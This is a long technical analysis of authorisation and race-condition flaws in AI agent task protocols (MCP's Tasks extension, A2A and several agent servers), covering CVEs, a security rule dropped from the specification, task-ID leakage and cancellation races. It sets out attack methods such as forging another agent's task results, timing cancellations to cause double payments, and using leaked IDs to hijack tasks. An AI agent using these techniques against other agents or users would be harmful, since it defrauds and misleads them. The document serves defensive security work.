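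Completing someone else's task can do more harm than cancelling it. If one agent asks another to check whether an invoice is genuine, an intruder can complete the task with the answer "genuine". The agent that asked gets a normal result and has no obvious reason to doubt it, whereas someone may investigate a failed task. Yaohui Wang, who found the flaw, confirmed in a local test that one agent could read another's task and complete it with a result it chose (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-53183 · Npm · @Agenticmail/Api*, 2026).

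The severity scores leave out forged results, which may be the most serious consequence. NVD's *CVE-2026-57494 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives a score of 7.1, based on high harm to confidentiality and none to integrity or availability. GitLab's *GHSA-hjwc-26pj-v3pm* (2026) uses an older version of the scale and gives 6.5, also based only on disclosure. An operator who prioritizes fixes by these scores will therefore give no weight to forged results.

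Wang's report suggests checking every request to list, read or change a task, and allowing it only from the agent that assigned the task, the agent that received it, administrators and anyone with explicit permission. If AgenticMail kept its capability model, it would at least have to stop showing task IDs to unrelated agents. That change would be smaller but more fragile, since any later search page or activity log that displayed the IDs would make tasks vulnerable again. AgenticMail fixed the flaw in version 0.9.64.

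### Polling without a login

OpenViking, Volcengine's software for managing AI agents' context, had a simpler flaw that let anyone poll for background tasks without logging in. It affected versions before 0.3.3, according to a vulnerability database entry dated 7 April (GCVE, 2026). One route listed the tasks and another returned a single task. Together they exposed each task's type, state, result and any errors, as well as the resources it used and the addresses of archives.

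An outsider could not cancel or change a task through these routes, but the routes also returned task results. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.9 on the current scale and 5.3 on the one used for the MCP flaws, and the harm to confidentiality as low. The confidentiality rating may be fair for a server whose background tasks do housekeeping, but it seems too low for one whose results contain customers' documents.

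### Stopping everyone's chats

The main danger in Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers, was sabotage. Any logged-in user could list the IDs of all active tasks, including those generating other people's chat responses, and stop them. Corgea's *Open WebUI* describes how one user could keep checking the list and cancel each new task as it appeared. Other users might then get no complete responses.

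Open WebUI checked that a chat belonged to the caller before listing that chat's tasks, but it didn't check ownership for general requests to list or stop tasks. On 4 December 2025, GCVE (2025) recorded the missing check for stopping tasks in version 0.6.33. The fix came in version 0.9.0, in April 2026.

The developers limited the general requests to administrators and added a way for users to stop tasks in their own chats. Each chat already had an owner, so the server could use that to decide who could stop its tasks. Adding an owner to every task would have meant changing how the software stored them. This approach works wherever a task belongs to something that already has access rules. The MCP library had no equivalent to a chat, so it needed the marker.

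### How the outsiders got the IDs

| System | Access the outsider needed | Tasks the outsider could list | What else the outsider could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Python SDK | A connection as an ordinary client | Every client's | Read results, take questions, cancel | 1.27.2 |
| AgenticMail | Any agent's API key | Those of any agent, by name | Claim, complete, fail | 0.9.64 |
| OpenViking | None | Every user's | Read results and errors | 0.3.3 |
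| Open WebUI | Any user account | Every active task | Stop | 0.9.0 |

In all four systems, the outsider could get the task IDs from the server, so longer or more random IDs would not have helped. An operator can test for this by starting a task in one account and listing tasks from another.

The same two accounts should also try to read, answer and cancel each other's tasks by ID. A task can be missing from every list and still be accessible to other clients by ID, as the MCP library's unmarked tasks are.

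Except on OpenViking's open routes, the servers could already tell callers apart but did not use this to decide who could act on a task. This may be because developers thought of tasks as internal bookkeeping. Open WebUI, for example, protected a user's chat but let anyone act on the job writing the next response in that chat.

### Evidence of attacks

There are no public reports of attacks that used CVE-2026-52870. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded its exploitation status as "none" on 16 July. By 27 November, the threat-tracking service OffSeq, which adds evidence of attacks to MITRE records, had found no reports of exploitation and had seen no attack traffic on its own sensors. It also listed a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days, as estimated by EPSS, a widely used statistical model. In July, CISA also recorded "none" for the session flaw, which OSV lists too.

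CISA lists the status of the OpenViking and Open WebUI flaws as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that someone has published a way to exploit them. The security company SecureLayer7's analysis of the MITRE entry includes a proof of concept for the MCP task flaw and credits Max Isbey, a maintainer of the library, with reporting the problem.

Attackers also had time to study the flaw before the CVE record appeared. Sonatype's *mcp 1.27.2* dates the repaired version to 29 May, almost seven weeks earlier. Such a delay gives users time to upgrade, but in open-source code the repair itself can reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. On 27 June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53226 · Pypi · Mcp Python Sdk* (2026) described the shared store and the missing check. Anyone who waited for the CVE record before upgrading was exposed to a publicly described flaw for at least 18 days.

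The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. An attacker's requests look the same as an owner's, and a server that never recorded who owned each task cannot use its task records to tell them apart afterwards. A victim who finds a task cancelled or stalled may blame a bug. OffSeq similarly warns that "a missing step is not evidence of safety" in its own findings.

The number of exposed servers was probably small, because the feature was experimental and developers had to switch it on. The number should also fall over time, because version 2 of the library, the default for new installations since 28 July, does not include the old task feature. Version 2 also launched without MCP's new Tasks extension, and Releasebot still lists the extension as missing from the release of 7 September. Python developers who wanted to offer the new kind of task at that point had to build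 the support themselves, including the ownership check.

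## July 2026: the authorisation rule missing from MCP's new Tasks extension

Developers who built that support would have worked from a specification that contains no instruction to make the check. MCP's release of 28 July 2026 moved tasks out of the core protocol and into an extension, whose security section omits an authorisation rule that was in the proposal the extension is based on. Mindgard found the gap when it searched the extension's text for words such as "auth", "owner" and "identity" and got no matches.

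### Tasks without sessions

The July release removed sessions from MCP and the handshake that opened a connection. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, calls this perhaps the biggest change in the release. Each request now carries its own protocol version and list of supported features, so an operator can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer.

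Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, had proposed removing sessions because clients opened and closed them at such different times that servers could not rely on them. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, while only 2.5% stored application data under it and 0.5% tied login data to it. A server that needs to remember something between calls can instead return a handle, such as the ID "bsk_a1b2c3" for a shopping basket, which the caller supplies on the next call.

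The Tasks extension works the same way, using the task ID as the handle. It dropped tasks/list and tasks/result, two of the four requests in the November version, and added tasks/update for answering questions. Clients can no longer run tasks on a server's behalf, so they no longer need the ownership checks that the November rules required of them.

SEP-2663, the Model Context Protocol proposal for the extension, explains why the task list was removed. On a server that cannot bind tasks to an authorisation context, the task ID is "the only line of defense". Such a server could previously have limited the list to the caller's session. Now, if two requests arrive with unrelated task IDs and no login, it cannot tell whether they came from the same client.

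The loss of sessions also undermines the MCP Python library's fix, which ties each task to the session that created it. A similar design failed in mcpkit, the Go library that SEP-2663 names as its reference implementation, according to mcpkit's *Tasks Tutorial*. The library looked up each task by its task ID and session ID together, which kept users apart under the older protocol. Under the new one, the session ID was an empty string for everybody, so every caller passed the session check. Users of a shared server could read, answer or cancel one another's tasks. The tutorial called this "a real isolation hole" and advised operators of shared servers to store tasks under the authenticated user until a planned fix arrived.

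Without sessions, the server needs another identifier that stays the same across one owner's requests and differs between owners. A login can supply one.

### The missing sentence

SEP-2663 became final on 15 May 2026 with four security points. The Model Context Protocol text for the extension has three.

| Subject | SEP-2663 | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Task IDs MUST be too random for a third party to guess; a server MAY use them as bearer tokens | Same |
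| Access | Servers MUST check on each task request that the client may access the task | Absent |
| Lists | Without tasks/list, a server cannot accidentally reveal one caller's tasks to another | Same |
| Questions from the server | Clients MUST treat them like the same questions asked outside a task | Same |

The missing rule reads, in part, "Servers MUST perform authentication and authorization checks on each task-related request". Mindgard found that the proposal's security section contains this rule but otherwise matches the extension's section exactly. The repository's history shows that a single commit, or saved set of changes, added the rule to the proposal and wrote the extension's section without it, so the rule was never in the extension.

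The rule now appears only on the proposal's page, which is marked as a historical record and directs developers to the current specification for authoritative requirements. That specification does not include the rule. The new extension also omits the November rule that a server MUST reject another context's requests, so a server can conform to the extension while accepting requests that the previous version required it to reject.

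Mindgard thinks the omission was probably a slip, and other differences between the documents support this. In June, for example, the extension's error code for a client that had not declared support for tasks was −32003, while the code on the proposal's page is −32021. The mcpkit library uses −32021, while the design notes for FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP servers, use −32003.

One possible reason for leaving the rule out, though, is that, as written, it requires authentication on every task request, which a server without logins cannot provide. The same proposal allows for such servers by letting them use task IDs as bearer tokens. Nothing in Mindgard's account suggests that the maintainers dropped the rule because of this conflict, but copying the sentence into the extension would create the same conflict there. November's version avoided the problem by applying its MUST only where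 the caller had an authorisation context.

### Why the conformance tests missed it

MCP has a conformance suite, a set of tests that check whether an implementation follows the specification. Its file for SEP-2663 lists each requirement with either a test or a reason for not having one. The access rule has no test because, according to the file, it is "not observable at the protocol level without coupling to a specific auth scheme". MCP's general policy on conformance tests allows a requirement to be excluded with only a stated reason if it can't be observed in protocol messages.

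This is reasonable for a suite that acts as one client, because a successful poll looks the same whether or not the server checked the caller. But a tester with two accounts can detect a missing check by creating a task in one and trying to read it from the other. Every server issues credentials in its own way, so the suite's user would need to supply two valid tokens, but this test would have exposed the flaw in mcpkit. The mcpkit project considered its shared store acceptable for the conformance tests because they cover only single-tenant setups.

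The suite's exclusion of the rule doesn't explain why the rule is missing from the extension. Mindgard points out that the extension requires unguessable IDs even though the suite excludes that requirement too, because no protocol message can prove an ID is random enough.

### Whether the core rules fill the gap

In one sentence, the MCP core specification's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server to confirm that each access token was issued for that server and to "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties". Mindgard reads this sentence as a rule about the token's intended destination. Under that reading, a server can comply and still give any logged-in caller any task, so tasks would still need a separate rule.

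That reading is a little too narrow. A stranger who receives another customer's medical report is surely an unauthorised party, so the general clause does prohibit some of what the missing rule would have. But the clause appears in a passage about servers that accept tokens meant for other services, where a developer writing a task handler is unlikely to look. It also covers only returned data. A stranger who cancels a task or responds to its input request gets back an empty acknowledgement, so a server could comply with the clause and still allow both.

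The guidance written specifically for tasks doesn't help much. The Model Context Protocol overview lists six steps for server developers. In the step headed "Check client capabilities", the server confirms that the client has declared support for tasks. This declaration comes from the client's own request and does not identify anyone. Mindgard also found an overview page for the extension that says "one caller's tasks are not visible to another". The specification claims only that a server cannot leak tasks through a list. A developer who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to write an ownership check.

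The official C# library leaves the check to developers less obviously. Its Model Context Protocol guide provides an in-memory task store for development and tests, and tells developers to write their own if they need "session isolation", although the July protocol has no sessions. The guide lists five requirements for such a store, including thread safety and durable creation, but not ownership. Its sample method for saving a user's answers receives the task ID and the answers but not the caller's identity. The library can stop an unauthorised user from creating a task, but controlling who may read or answer it afterwards requires a separate check.

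### The case for an unguessable ID

Relying on a secret ID is a legitimate design. Some servers have no accounts, so Alexander notes that they can check only whether a requester has the ID. Password-reset links and documents shared with "anyone with the link" are protected the same way. Alexander recommends generating IDs with at least 128 bits from a cryptographically secure random source and limiting their lifetime.

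It also lets a client resume after a crash, or hand a job to another agent, with nothing but the ID.

The removal of tasks/list strengthens the case considerably, because in the four flawed systems described above, the server gave outsiders the task IDs. The new extension has no standard request that does this, so an attacker would have to guess an ID or find one that has leaked.

The example IDs in the extension are version 4 UUIDs, the format assumed in the earlier estimate of guessing time. With N possible IDs and T live tasks, each random guess hits a live task with probability T/N, so the first hit takes N/T guesses on average. For 122 random bits and a million live tasks, that is 2¹²² ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 5.3 × 10³⁰ guesses, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years at a million guesses a second.

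This is roughly 12 million times the age of the universe, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Few servers have a million live tasks, and fewer would tolerate a million failed requests a second. The same calculation for other lengths shows how much depends on the number of random bits:

| Random bits in the ID | Average time to the first hit |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.004 seconds |
| 64 | 7 months |
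| 122 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 128 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

The extension requires "sufficient entropy" without giving a number. Mindgard argues that even a version 1 UUID would satisfy this wording. Such an ID consists mainly of a timestamp and an identifier for the machine, so an attacker could create a task on the same machine and copy most of the ID. The timestamp counts in steps of 100 nanoseconds, which leaves ten million possibilities if the attacker knows the second in which the victim's task began. At a thousand guesses a second, trying them all takes less than three hours. Such an ID surely fails a rule against guessable IDs, but a developer who sees a long string of letters and digits may not realise this. Naming a random format or a minimum of 122 bits would make the requirement clear.

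### How task IDs leak

The length of a task ID offers no protection once an attacker has the ID, and the protocol exposes it to many systems that could record it. Every HTTP request to read, update or cancel a task carries the ID in a routing header called Mcp-Name. The sample requests in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) show the ID in both the header and the body of each poll. A client that polls a one-hour task every five seconds sends the ID 720 times in headers alone.

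An access token is sent just as often, but operators know it is secret, and logging tools commonly hide the Authorization header that carries it. The name "Mcp-Name" doesn't indicate that the header is sensitive. An operator investigating a routing fault has good reason to log it, and may then send the log to a contractor or attach it to a support ticket.

An ID could also leak through a language model's context. Backslash Security, which sells security software, warns that handles now appear in conversations, so anyone who sees a transcript pasted into a Jira ticket or Slack message can use them. Alexander accepts that handles will appear in chat logs and in instructions between agents, but considers this wider exposure rather than a new kind of vulnerability, because a leaked session ID could already let another user take over a session.

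The warning applies less directly to task IDs than to shopping basket IDs. A model has to remember a basket's ID to supply it with each call, but the client application can poll a task without involving the model. The standard call in FastMCP's *Background Tasks (SEP-2663)* works this way and returns only the finished result. The risk returns if a developer gives the model a tool for checking on jobs, or if an agent gives the user a task ID as a reference number. Application developers can largely avoid this kind of leak, but they cannot remove the ID from the routing header.

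### What a leaked ID gives access to

The extension specifies no access check before a server returns a completed task's result. An attacker with a leaked task ID can also keep receiving updates on the task, because a `subscriptions/listen` request takes a list of task IDs and each update contains the complete task.

Mindgard found no access rule in the core specification's page on subscriptions either, and advises servers to check who owns each task ID in the list. If a server checks only when the subscription opens, someone who later loses access to a task can keep receiving its updates until the connection closes.

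Support for task notifications may still be rare among servers. The C# library's guide lists them as not yet implemented, FastMCP's design postponed them to a later version, and mcpkit did not send them under the new protocol. The Elixir library ExMCP does send them, and limits them to authorised subscribers. Developers who add notifications later will need to include an authorisation check for them, even if they have already protected tasks/get.

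A short lifetime would limit how long a leaked ID stays useful, but the extension lets a server set the lifetime to null, meaning unlimited, or extend it while the task runs. The server may delete a task when its lifetime expires, but does not have to. The extension drops November's recommendations to enforce a maximum lifetime and to limit the rate of task requests, although servers may still slow down clients that poll too often.

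By contrast, the core specification recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working. If a server accepts a task ID without a login, the ID is also a credential, but this advice doesn't apply to it.

### When the owner's credentials end

Suppose an employee starts a ten-hour export of customer records and loses their account after two hours. The extension does not specify whether the server should stop the export or who may download the result. Revoking the employee's MCP token may not stop the export, because the server must use a separate token to call another service and may keep reading records with that token. If the server requires only the task ID, the former employee can still download the finished export.

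Mindgard recommends that a task last no longer than the credential behind it, and that operators decide in advance what happens to running tasks when they revoke that credential. If "credential" means a single access token, this conflicts with the advice to keep tokens short-lived, since a one-hour token would end the export nine hours early. Tying the limit to the user's underlying permission works better. The server would store the user's identity with the task, accept any valid token for the same user, and stop the task or block access to it when the permission ends. The owner could then collect the task with a new token, which the extension neither guarantees nor rules out.

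### Errors that reveal a task

The extension specifies error code −32602 for a task ID that is invalid or does not exist, but has no error code for a task that belongs to someone else. A server can avoid revealing that such a task exists by replying "Task not found" whenever the caller has no access, as the repaired Python library does. This reply is technically untrue if the task exists, but nothing in the extension forbids it. Mindgard itself advises returning the same error in both cases, so its conclusion that even a careful developer cannot avoid leaking a task's existence goes too far.

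The extension's sample messages make the mistake easy, however. They include "Task not found" and "Task has expired", and a stranger who receives the second learns that the ID was once real. Alexander recommends clear expiry messages for handles because a model told that its basket has expired can create another. A server with logins can return "Task has expired" to the owner and "Task not found" to everyone else. Replies to updates and cancellations need the same care, because a server that returns an empty acknowledgement for someone else's task but an error for an invented ID lets a stranger learn which IDs are real.

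Subscriptions could leak the same information in bulk. When a client submits a list of task IDs, the server's acknowledgement lists the ones it has agreed to send updates for. If the server drops unknown IDs but accepts any real ID, regardless of who owns the task, a stranger could test thousands of IDs with a single request. A rate limit that counts requests would barely slow this down.

The harm from an existence leak depends on how easy the task IDs are to guess. If an ID has 122 random bits, an attacker will not find a task by guessing, so the error can only confirm an ID that they already have. If the server also has no ownership check, they can use that ID to read the task. The leak matters more when a server protects its tasks but builds their IDs from something meaningful, such as an invoice number. A competitor could then learn that a particular invoice is being processed, but could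 not see its contents.

### How libraries have responded

Mindgard warns that a rule missing from a specification can do more damage than a check missing from one server, because every implementation that follows the text will have the same flaw. In practice, libraries have made different choices:

| Library | How it separates one caller's tasks from another's |
|---|---|
| FastMCP | Storage keys include the caller's authorisation scope |
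| ExMCP | Each task's owner record includes the user, tenant and endpoint |
| mcpkit, June 2026 | By session ID, which is empty for everyone under the new protocol |
| C# library | Leaves it to the developer's own task store |

FastMCP's developers kept the keys from an earlier version as its authorisation layer, and describe them as stronger than the extension's wording on bearer tokens. ExMCP adds the owner automatically when it creates a task. A library can therefore provide the check without changing the protocol's messages.

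But mcpkit was the reference implementation for a proposal that contained the rule, and its tasks still lacked proper isolation on shared servers. The Python library also violated November's MUST requirement. Restoring the rule would therefore not guarantee safe servers, but it would give customers and auditors clear grounds to call an unprotected server defective. At present, a vendor whose server accepts any task ID from any logged-in user can say that the server follows the extension.

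### Whether the maintainers have restored the rule

The extension's text had only three security points by 12 June 2026, more than six weeks before the release. According to Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), which lists no fix, the company discovered the omission of the authorisation rule on 27 July, reported it to the maintainers on 30 July and published its findings on 20 August.

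On 26 November, the proposal's page still contained the access rule and was still labelled a historical record. Changes made after a proposal becomes final do not appear on its page, so the page does not show whether anyone has corrected the extension. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the maintainers had restored the rule, and no statement that they had decided against it. Mindgard made the last dated inspection of the extension's repository in August and found the rule missing.

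A correction would still be fairly easy to make. The Agentic AI Foundation lists Tasks as one of MCP's two official extensions, but Mindgard found that the repository's introduction called it experimental and not official. On 5 September, *fastmcp-tasks* (Lowin and Nowack, 2026), the package that adds Tasks to FastMCP, still described the extension's schema as a draft. The correction would need only a sentence requiring servers that can identify their callers to check each caller's access, with no new field or message.

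## Races between cancelling, answering and finishing a task

That requirement would block unauthorized users, but race conditions can disrupt a task even when everyone acting on it has permission. Cancellation causes most of these problems because it races with work already under way.

### What a cancel request promises

In the Tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that receives a valid cancel request must return an empty acknowledgement, which confirms only that the request arrived. The server need not do anything else, so the task may stay in "working" and may still end as "completed" or "failed".

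In the November 2025 version, the server responded to a cancel request by returning the task with its state after the attempt. SEP-2663, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the extension, dropped this because a separate worker process often runs the task and controls when it stops. The server that receives the request may not have the outcome yet, so a client has to poll to get it.

However, the extension also gives clients less reason to poll after cancelling. The November text of the Model Context Protocol advised clients to keep polling until the task reached a terminal state or needed input. The extension advises them to poll until the task ends or they cancel it, and lets them delete all their stored data about the task as soon as they send the cancellation request. SEP-2663 argues that a delayed cancellation is harmless because the client's behaviour does not depend on the result.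 That is true of a client that no longer wants a report, but not of one that cancels a payment in order to make another. Since the extension has no list request, a client that has deleted the task ID cannot check later whether the task was cancelled.

A2A's cancel request returns the updated task. Like MCP, A2A's specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed, since the task may have finished or the agent may not support cancellation "at its current stage". If the task can no longer be cancelled, the server can return TaskNotCancelableError. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents one A2A service, specifies HTTP status 409, "Conflict", for a task that has already ended. An A2A client can therefore often learn the outcome from the reply, whereas an MCP client has to poll for it. The A2A client still has to check the task's state in the reply, because a successful response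 doesn't always mean the task was cancelled.

Repeating a cancel request is safe in A2A, but the reply can be confusing. The specification calls cancellation idempotent, so a repeat has no further effect. Yet it also lists already cancelled tasks among those that cannot be cancelled, and a server that has deleted the task may return "not found". If a client loses the first reply and tries again, "not cancelable" could mean that the first request worked or that the task finished before that request arrived. The client has to read the task to find out which.

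Some A2A agents could not cancel tasks. In January 2026, ryleymao (2026) reported that the cancel function in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, only raised a "not implemented" error. The proposed fix keeps a table of running tasks and puts a lock around it, so that two requests cannot change the table at once. The lock protects the server's own records but has no effect on a payment that the task has already sent to a bank.

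### Illustration: a payment cancelled too late

Suppose a company's purchasing agent sends a payment agent a request to pay a €4,000 invoice, then cancels the task to use a different account. The payment agent's worker checks the task's state once, just before contacting the bank.

| Time | Event | Recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The client requests the payment; the server creates task A | A: working |
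| 10:00:05.000 | The worker reads the state and decides to pay | A: working |
| 10:00:05.010 | A cancel request arrives; the server reads the same state | A: working |
| 10:00:05.020 | The worker sends the payment to the bank | A: working |
| 10:00:05.030 | The server records the cancellation and replies | A: cancelled |
| 10:00:05.900 | The bank confirms the payment to the worker | A: cancelled |
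| 10:00:30.000 | The client creates task B to pay from the other account | B: working |
| 10:00:36.000 | The bank confirms the second payment | B: completed |

Just before 10:00:06, the company has paid the supplier, but the record shows the task as cancelled. Half a minute later, the company has paid twice. Every request was valid and came from the task's owner.

The outcome depends on when the cancel request takes effect:

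| When the cancellation takes effect | What happens to the payment | Accurate final state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the worker's check | The worker never sends it | Cancelled |
| Between the check and the payment | The worker sends it anyway | Completed |
| Between the payment and the bank's reply | The worker has sent it, and nobody knows the outcome yet | Completed, if the bank accepts it |
| After the worker records the receipt | The payment stands | Completed |

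Both protocols let a task end as "completed" after a cancel request, so the server could have kept an accurate record in every case. The error was recording "cancelled" before confirming that the worker had stopped. Letting the worker later change "cancelled" to "completed" would be a poor fix, because a terminal state would no longer be final and a client that had stopped polling would never receive the correction.

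The official C# library for MCP can produce the first wrong outcome, in which the supplier has been paid but the task is recorded as cancelled. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to the library, its built-in handler sets the stored state to "cancelled" before it signals the tool to stop. Task stores must also ignore any attempt to complete, fail or cancel a task that has already ended, so a late cancellation can't overwrite a result. But if the tool returns a receipt after the cancellation, the store must discard it under the same rule. Developers who use this handler for payments need a separate record of what the tool has sent.

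Two independent A2A libraries avoid this by recording cancel requests separately from the final state. In a2akit, a Python toolkit, every cancellation goes through a registry of signals, even for a task that hasn't started, and the worker checks the registry before it starts a task. According to a2akit's documentation, cancelling instantly would let the task manager and the worker write to the same task at once. The Rust library turul-a2a also has a separate operation for storing a cancel request.

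The drawback is that a task may appear active for some time after its owner has cancelled it, and a stuck worker may never respond to the signal. a2akit has a configurable timeout after which it forces cancellation. But setting the state to "cancelled" while the worker might still be running brings the original problem back, so forced cancellation is better suited to a task that writes a report than to one that makes a payment.

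### Who could cause the wrong outcome on purpose

The supplier gains most from a double payment. If it controls the payment agent, or an agent in between, it can acknowledge the cancellation, let the payment proceed and wait for the client to try again. The extension permits a server to acknowledge a cancellation and finish the work anyway, so the client would struggle to tell fraud from a slow worker.

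A client can also exploit the race. Suppose a marketing agent charges only for completed tasks. A customer could order a mailing and cancel while the agent is sending it. If the server records "cancelled" at once, the emails go out and the customer pays nothing.

A stranger could also interfere if the server lacks an access check, as in CVE-2026-52870, the Python library flaw that let any connected client cancel other clients' tasks.

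The attacker does not need precise timing. In the illustration, the worker is committed to paying for 0.9 seconds, from its check until the bank's confirmation. If an attacker cancels at a random moment within a minute that contains this window, the chance of hitting it is 0.9 ÷ 60, or 1.5%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. With a progress message such as "Contacting the bank", the attacker would not need to guess.

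A malicious server can cause the client to send a cancel request. The C# client has a safeguard against servers that stay in "input_required" without asking anything new. By default, it sends a cancel request and raises an error after 60 consecutive polls like this, which takes about a minute at one poll a second. The server can wait for the cancel request and finish the work anyway, leaving the application with an error that looks like a reason to retry. The safeguard prevents an endless loop, but an application that moves money should treat the error as "outcome unknown".

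### Check-then-act faults

The payment worker checked the state and then acted as if the state could not have changed in the meantime. Programmers call this a check-then-act fault, and security researchers call it time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). In the illustration, 20 milliseconds pass between the check and the payment. A faster worker would make the fault rarer but not remove it.

A person's permission can also change between the server's check and the worker's action. Suppose a manager approves a payment at 9:00, and the server checks her permission and queues the approval. At 9:10 the company removes her from the project, and at 9:20 the worker acts on her approval. This gap is usually too short to notice in an ordinary web request, but it can last hours in a long-running task. The company might reasonably decide that her approval stands, since she had the authority when she gave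 it. But it should decide this deliberately, because otherwise the outcome depends on how long the approval waits in the queue.

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turn the A2A specification into a state machine and identify eleven weaknesses, including "Concurrent Access TOCTOU". They classify it as tampering and elevation of privilege, with harm to integrity and confidentiality, and link it to the specification's sections on sending messages and on core data objects. The paper explains three of its findings in detail, but lists this one only in a table, without the sequence of requests that would cause it.

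Those two parts of the specification suggest a mechanism. A2A agents may accept further messages for any task that has not ended, and a server's policy may let several clients work on the same task. The standard task record has no version number. Two clients can therefore read the same state and send conflicting instructions, and the protocol gives the server no standard way to tell the second client that its information is out of date. This explains the tampering, but the elevation of privilege is harder to explain. A permission that changes between the check and the action would fit the description.

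The finding concerns what A2A requires, so it doesn't show that every A2A server has the fault. A server can prevent conflicting writes without breaking the protocol, but it cannot determine what a user saw before clicking "Cancel". In Google Cloud's reference for the A2A data format, a cancel request contains the task ID, an optional routing value and free-form metadata. MCP's cancel request takes only the task ID. A user who last polled five seconds ago therefore cannot make the cancellation conditional on the task still waiting for confirmation. A client and server could agree to put an expected version in A2A's metadata, but other servers would probably ignore it.

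### How SEP-2663 prevents some races

Task creation is the only step where MCP requires the server's records to be up to date before it replies. Large services often keep several copies of a database, and changes take time to reach them all. If the server replied too early, the client's first poll might reach a copy that did not yet contain the task. The client could not tell whether the task was late or lost, and might create it again. SEP-2663 therefore requires the server to wait until a read of the new ID would succeed, even though this slows creation on some distributed systems.

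The proposal also prevents an old answer from being applied to a new question. Suppose a server sends the question "Pay €40 to Acme?" under the key "confirm". The user agrees, but the client gets no acknowledgement and sends the answer again. Meanwhile, the server has accepted the first copy and sent a new question, "Pay €4,000 to Birch?", under the same key. Without this protection, the second copy would approve the larger payment when it arrived.

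Under SEP-2663, a server MUST NOT use one key for two different questions during a task's lifetime, so an old answer cannot match a new question. A client SHOULD also skip questions whose keys it has already seen, so if the server reused a key, the user might never see the request for €4,000 while the server waits for a reply. Keys need to be unique only within a task, so a client should store them with the task ID. The uniqueness rule also doesn't cover keys from questions the server asked before creating the task.

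The server SHOULD ignore an answer if the question has already been answered or replaced, or if the answer uses a key that the server never issued. The C# library's in-memory store also ignores answers to tasks that have ended.

An earlier draft of the redesign let clients send answers as part of a poll. A client that repeated a failed poll could have submitted the same answer twice, and a proxy between client and server could not safely repeat or cache polls. SEP-2663 moved answers to tasks/update so that polling only reads the task. This adds one exchange to each round of questions.

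A2A has no key that links an answer to a question. The client answers by sending a message with the task ID, and the message's own ID identifies only that message. A server that remembers message IDs can discard an exact duplicate, but this check does not catch a delayed "yes" that first arrives after another client has answered the question and the server has asked a new one.

### Whether to ignore or reject a late answer

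Mindgard advises servers to reject answers to questions that are not open, but SEP-2663 recommends ignoring them. Because SEP-2663 uses SHOULD for this recommendation, a server with a good reason can reject them instead.

Ignoring late answers makes retries simple. If a client loses the acknowledgement and resends its answer, the server acknowledges it again and changes nothing. An error would be misleading, because the first copy succeeded. Honest clients will also send late answers fairly often, since the server may acknowledge an answer before the task's visible state changes. A client that does not track which keys it has already answered could then see the old question on its next poll and answer it twice.

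But an empty acknowledgement can hide a disagreement. Suppose two colleagues see the same request to approve a payment. One answers "yes", and the other answers "no" a second later. The server acknowledges both answers but ignores the "no", so the second colleague believes she stopped the payment.

A server can support retries without hiding conflicts by storing the accepted answer for each key. If the same caller resends the same answer, the server acknowledges it. If the answer differs, or the server has replaced the question or never sent it, the server returns an error. The server must check access first so that the error reveals nothing to an unauthorized caller.

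One request can contain answers to several questions, so a single late answer might cause the server to reject the whole request, including answers that the task needs. The server should either apply none of the answers and identify the key that caused the error, or apply the valid ones and let the client find out about the rest by polling. The first option is easier for a client to understand. For a question such as the user's preferred file format, the extra work is hardly worthwhile, and the server can ignore late answers. For payments and deletions, a conflicting answer should produce an error.

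### Lost replies and duplicate tasks

The rule on durable creation means the task exists before the server replies, so if a connection failure loses the reply, the task runs without the client knowing its ID. The client then cannot poll the task, answer its input requests or cancel it. In MCP the client cannot look for the task either, because tasks/list, which would have let owners recover lost tasks, was removed to protect them from strangers. As in the November design, repeating the call may start a second job.

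A2A servers choose the task ID too, but the client can search its task list. Every message must also have a messageId chosen by its sender. A server can store the messageId and return the existing task when the same message arrives again. The specification makes duplicate detection optional, so clients cannot rely on it unless the operator promises it.

A server that detects duplicates should look up the messageId together with the authenticated caller. Otherwise, if two customers happen to choose the same messageId, the second might receive the first one's task. A2A had this problem at its launch, when clients chose the task IDs.

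A2A's default settings make a lost reply more likely. Unless the client sets "return_immediately", the server holds its reply to an ordinary message until the task ends or pauses. If the connection breaks 90 minutes into a two-hour job, the client may not yet have received the task ID. The client can avoid this by setting the option or by opening a stream. If the server creates a task, the stream must begin with that task.

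An attacker who controls part of the network could cause duplicates by letting requests through and dropping the replies, without reading encrypted traffic. A dishonest supplier that runs an intermediary agent could do the same by forwarding the payment request and then reporting a timeout to the client.

### Responses delivered to the wrong client

MCP requests are numbered, but a server cannot use the numbers to recognise duplicates from different clients. The TypeScript library's default client counts up from 0, so two clients soon use the same numbers, and servers built with that library could confuse their requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) classifies the flaw as a race condition with a severity of 7.1 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected.

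GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (4 February 2026) describes two ways this happened. In the first, a developer used one transport, the object that handles an HTTP connection, for several clients. The transport kept a table that matched each request number to the connection waiting for the response. If Alice and Bob both had a request number 3 in progress, Bob's entry replaced Alice's, and her response went to him.

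In the second, several transports shared one server object. That object stored only the latest transport, so a progress report or question meant for Alice could go to Bob if their request numbers matched. If the numbers did not match, the library raised an error. Notifications not tied to a request went to the most recently connected client.

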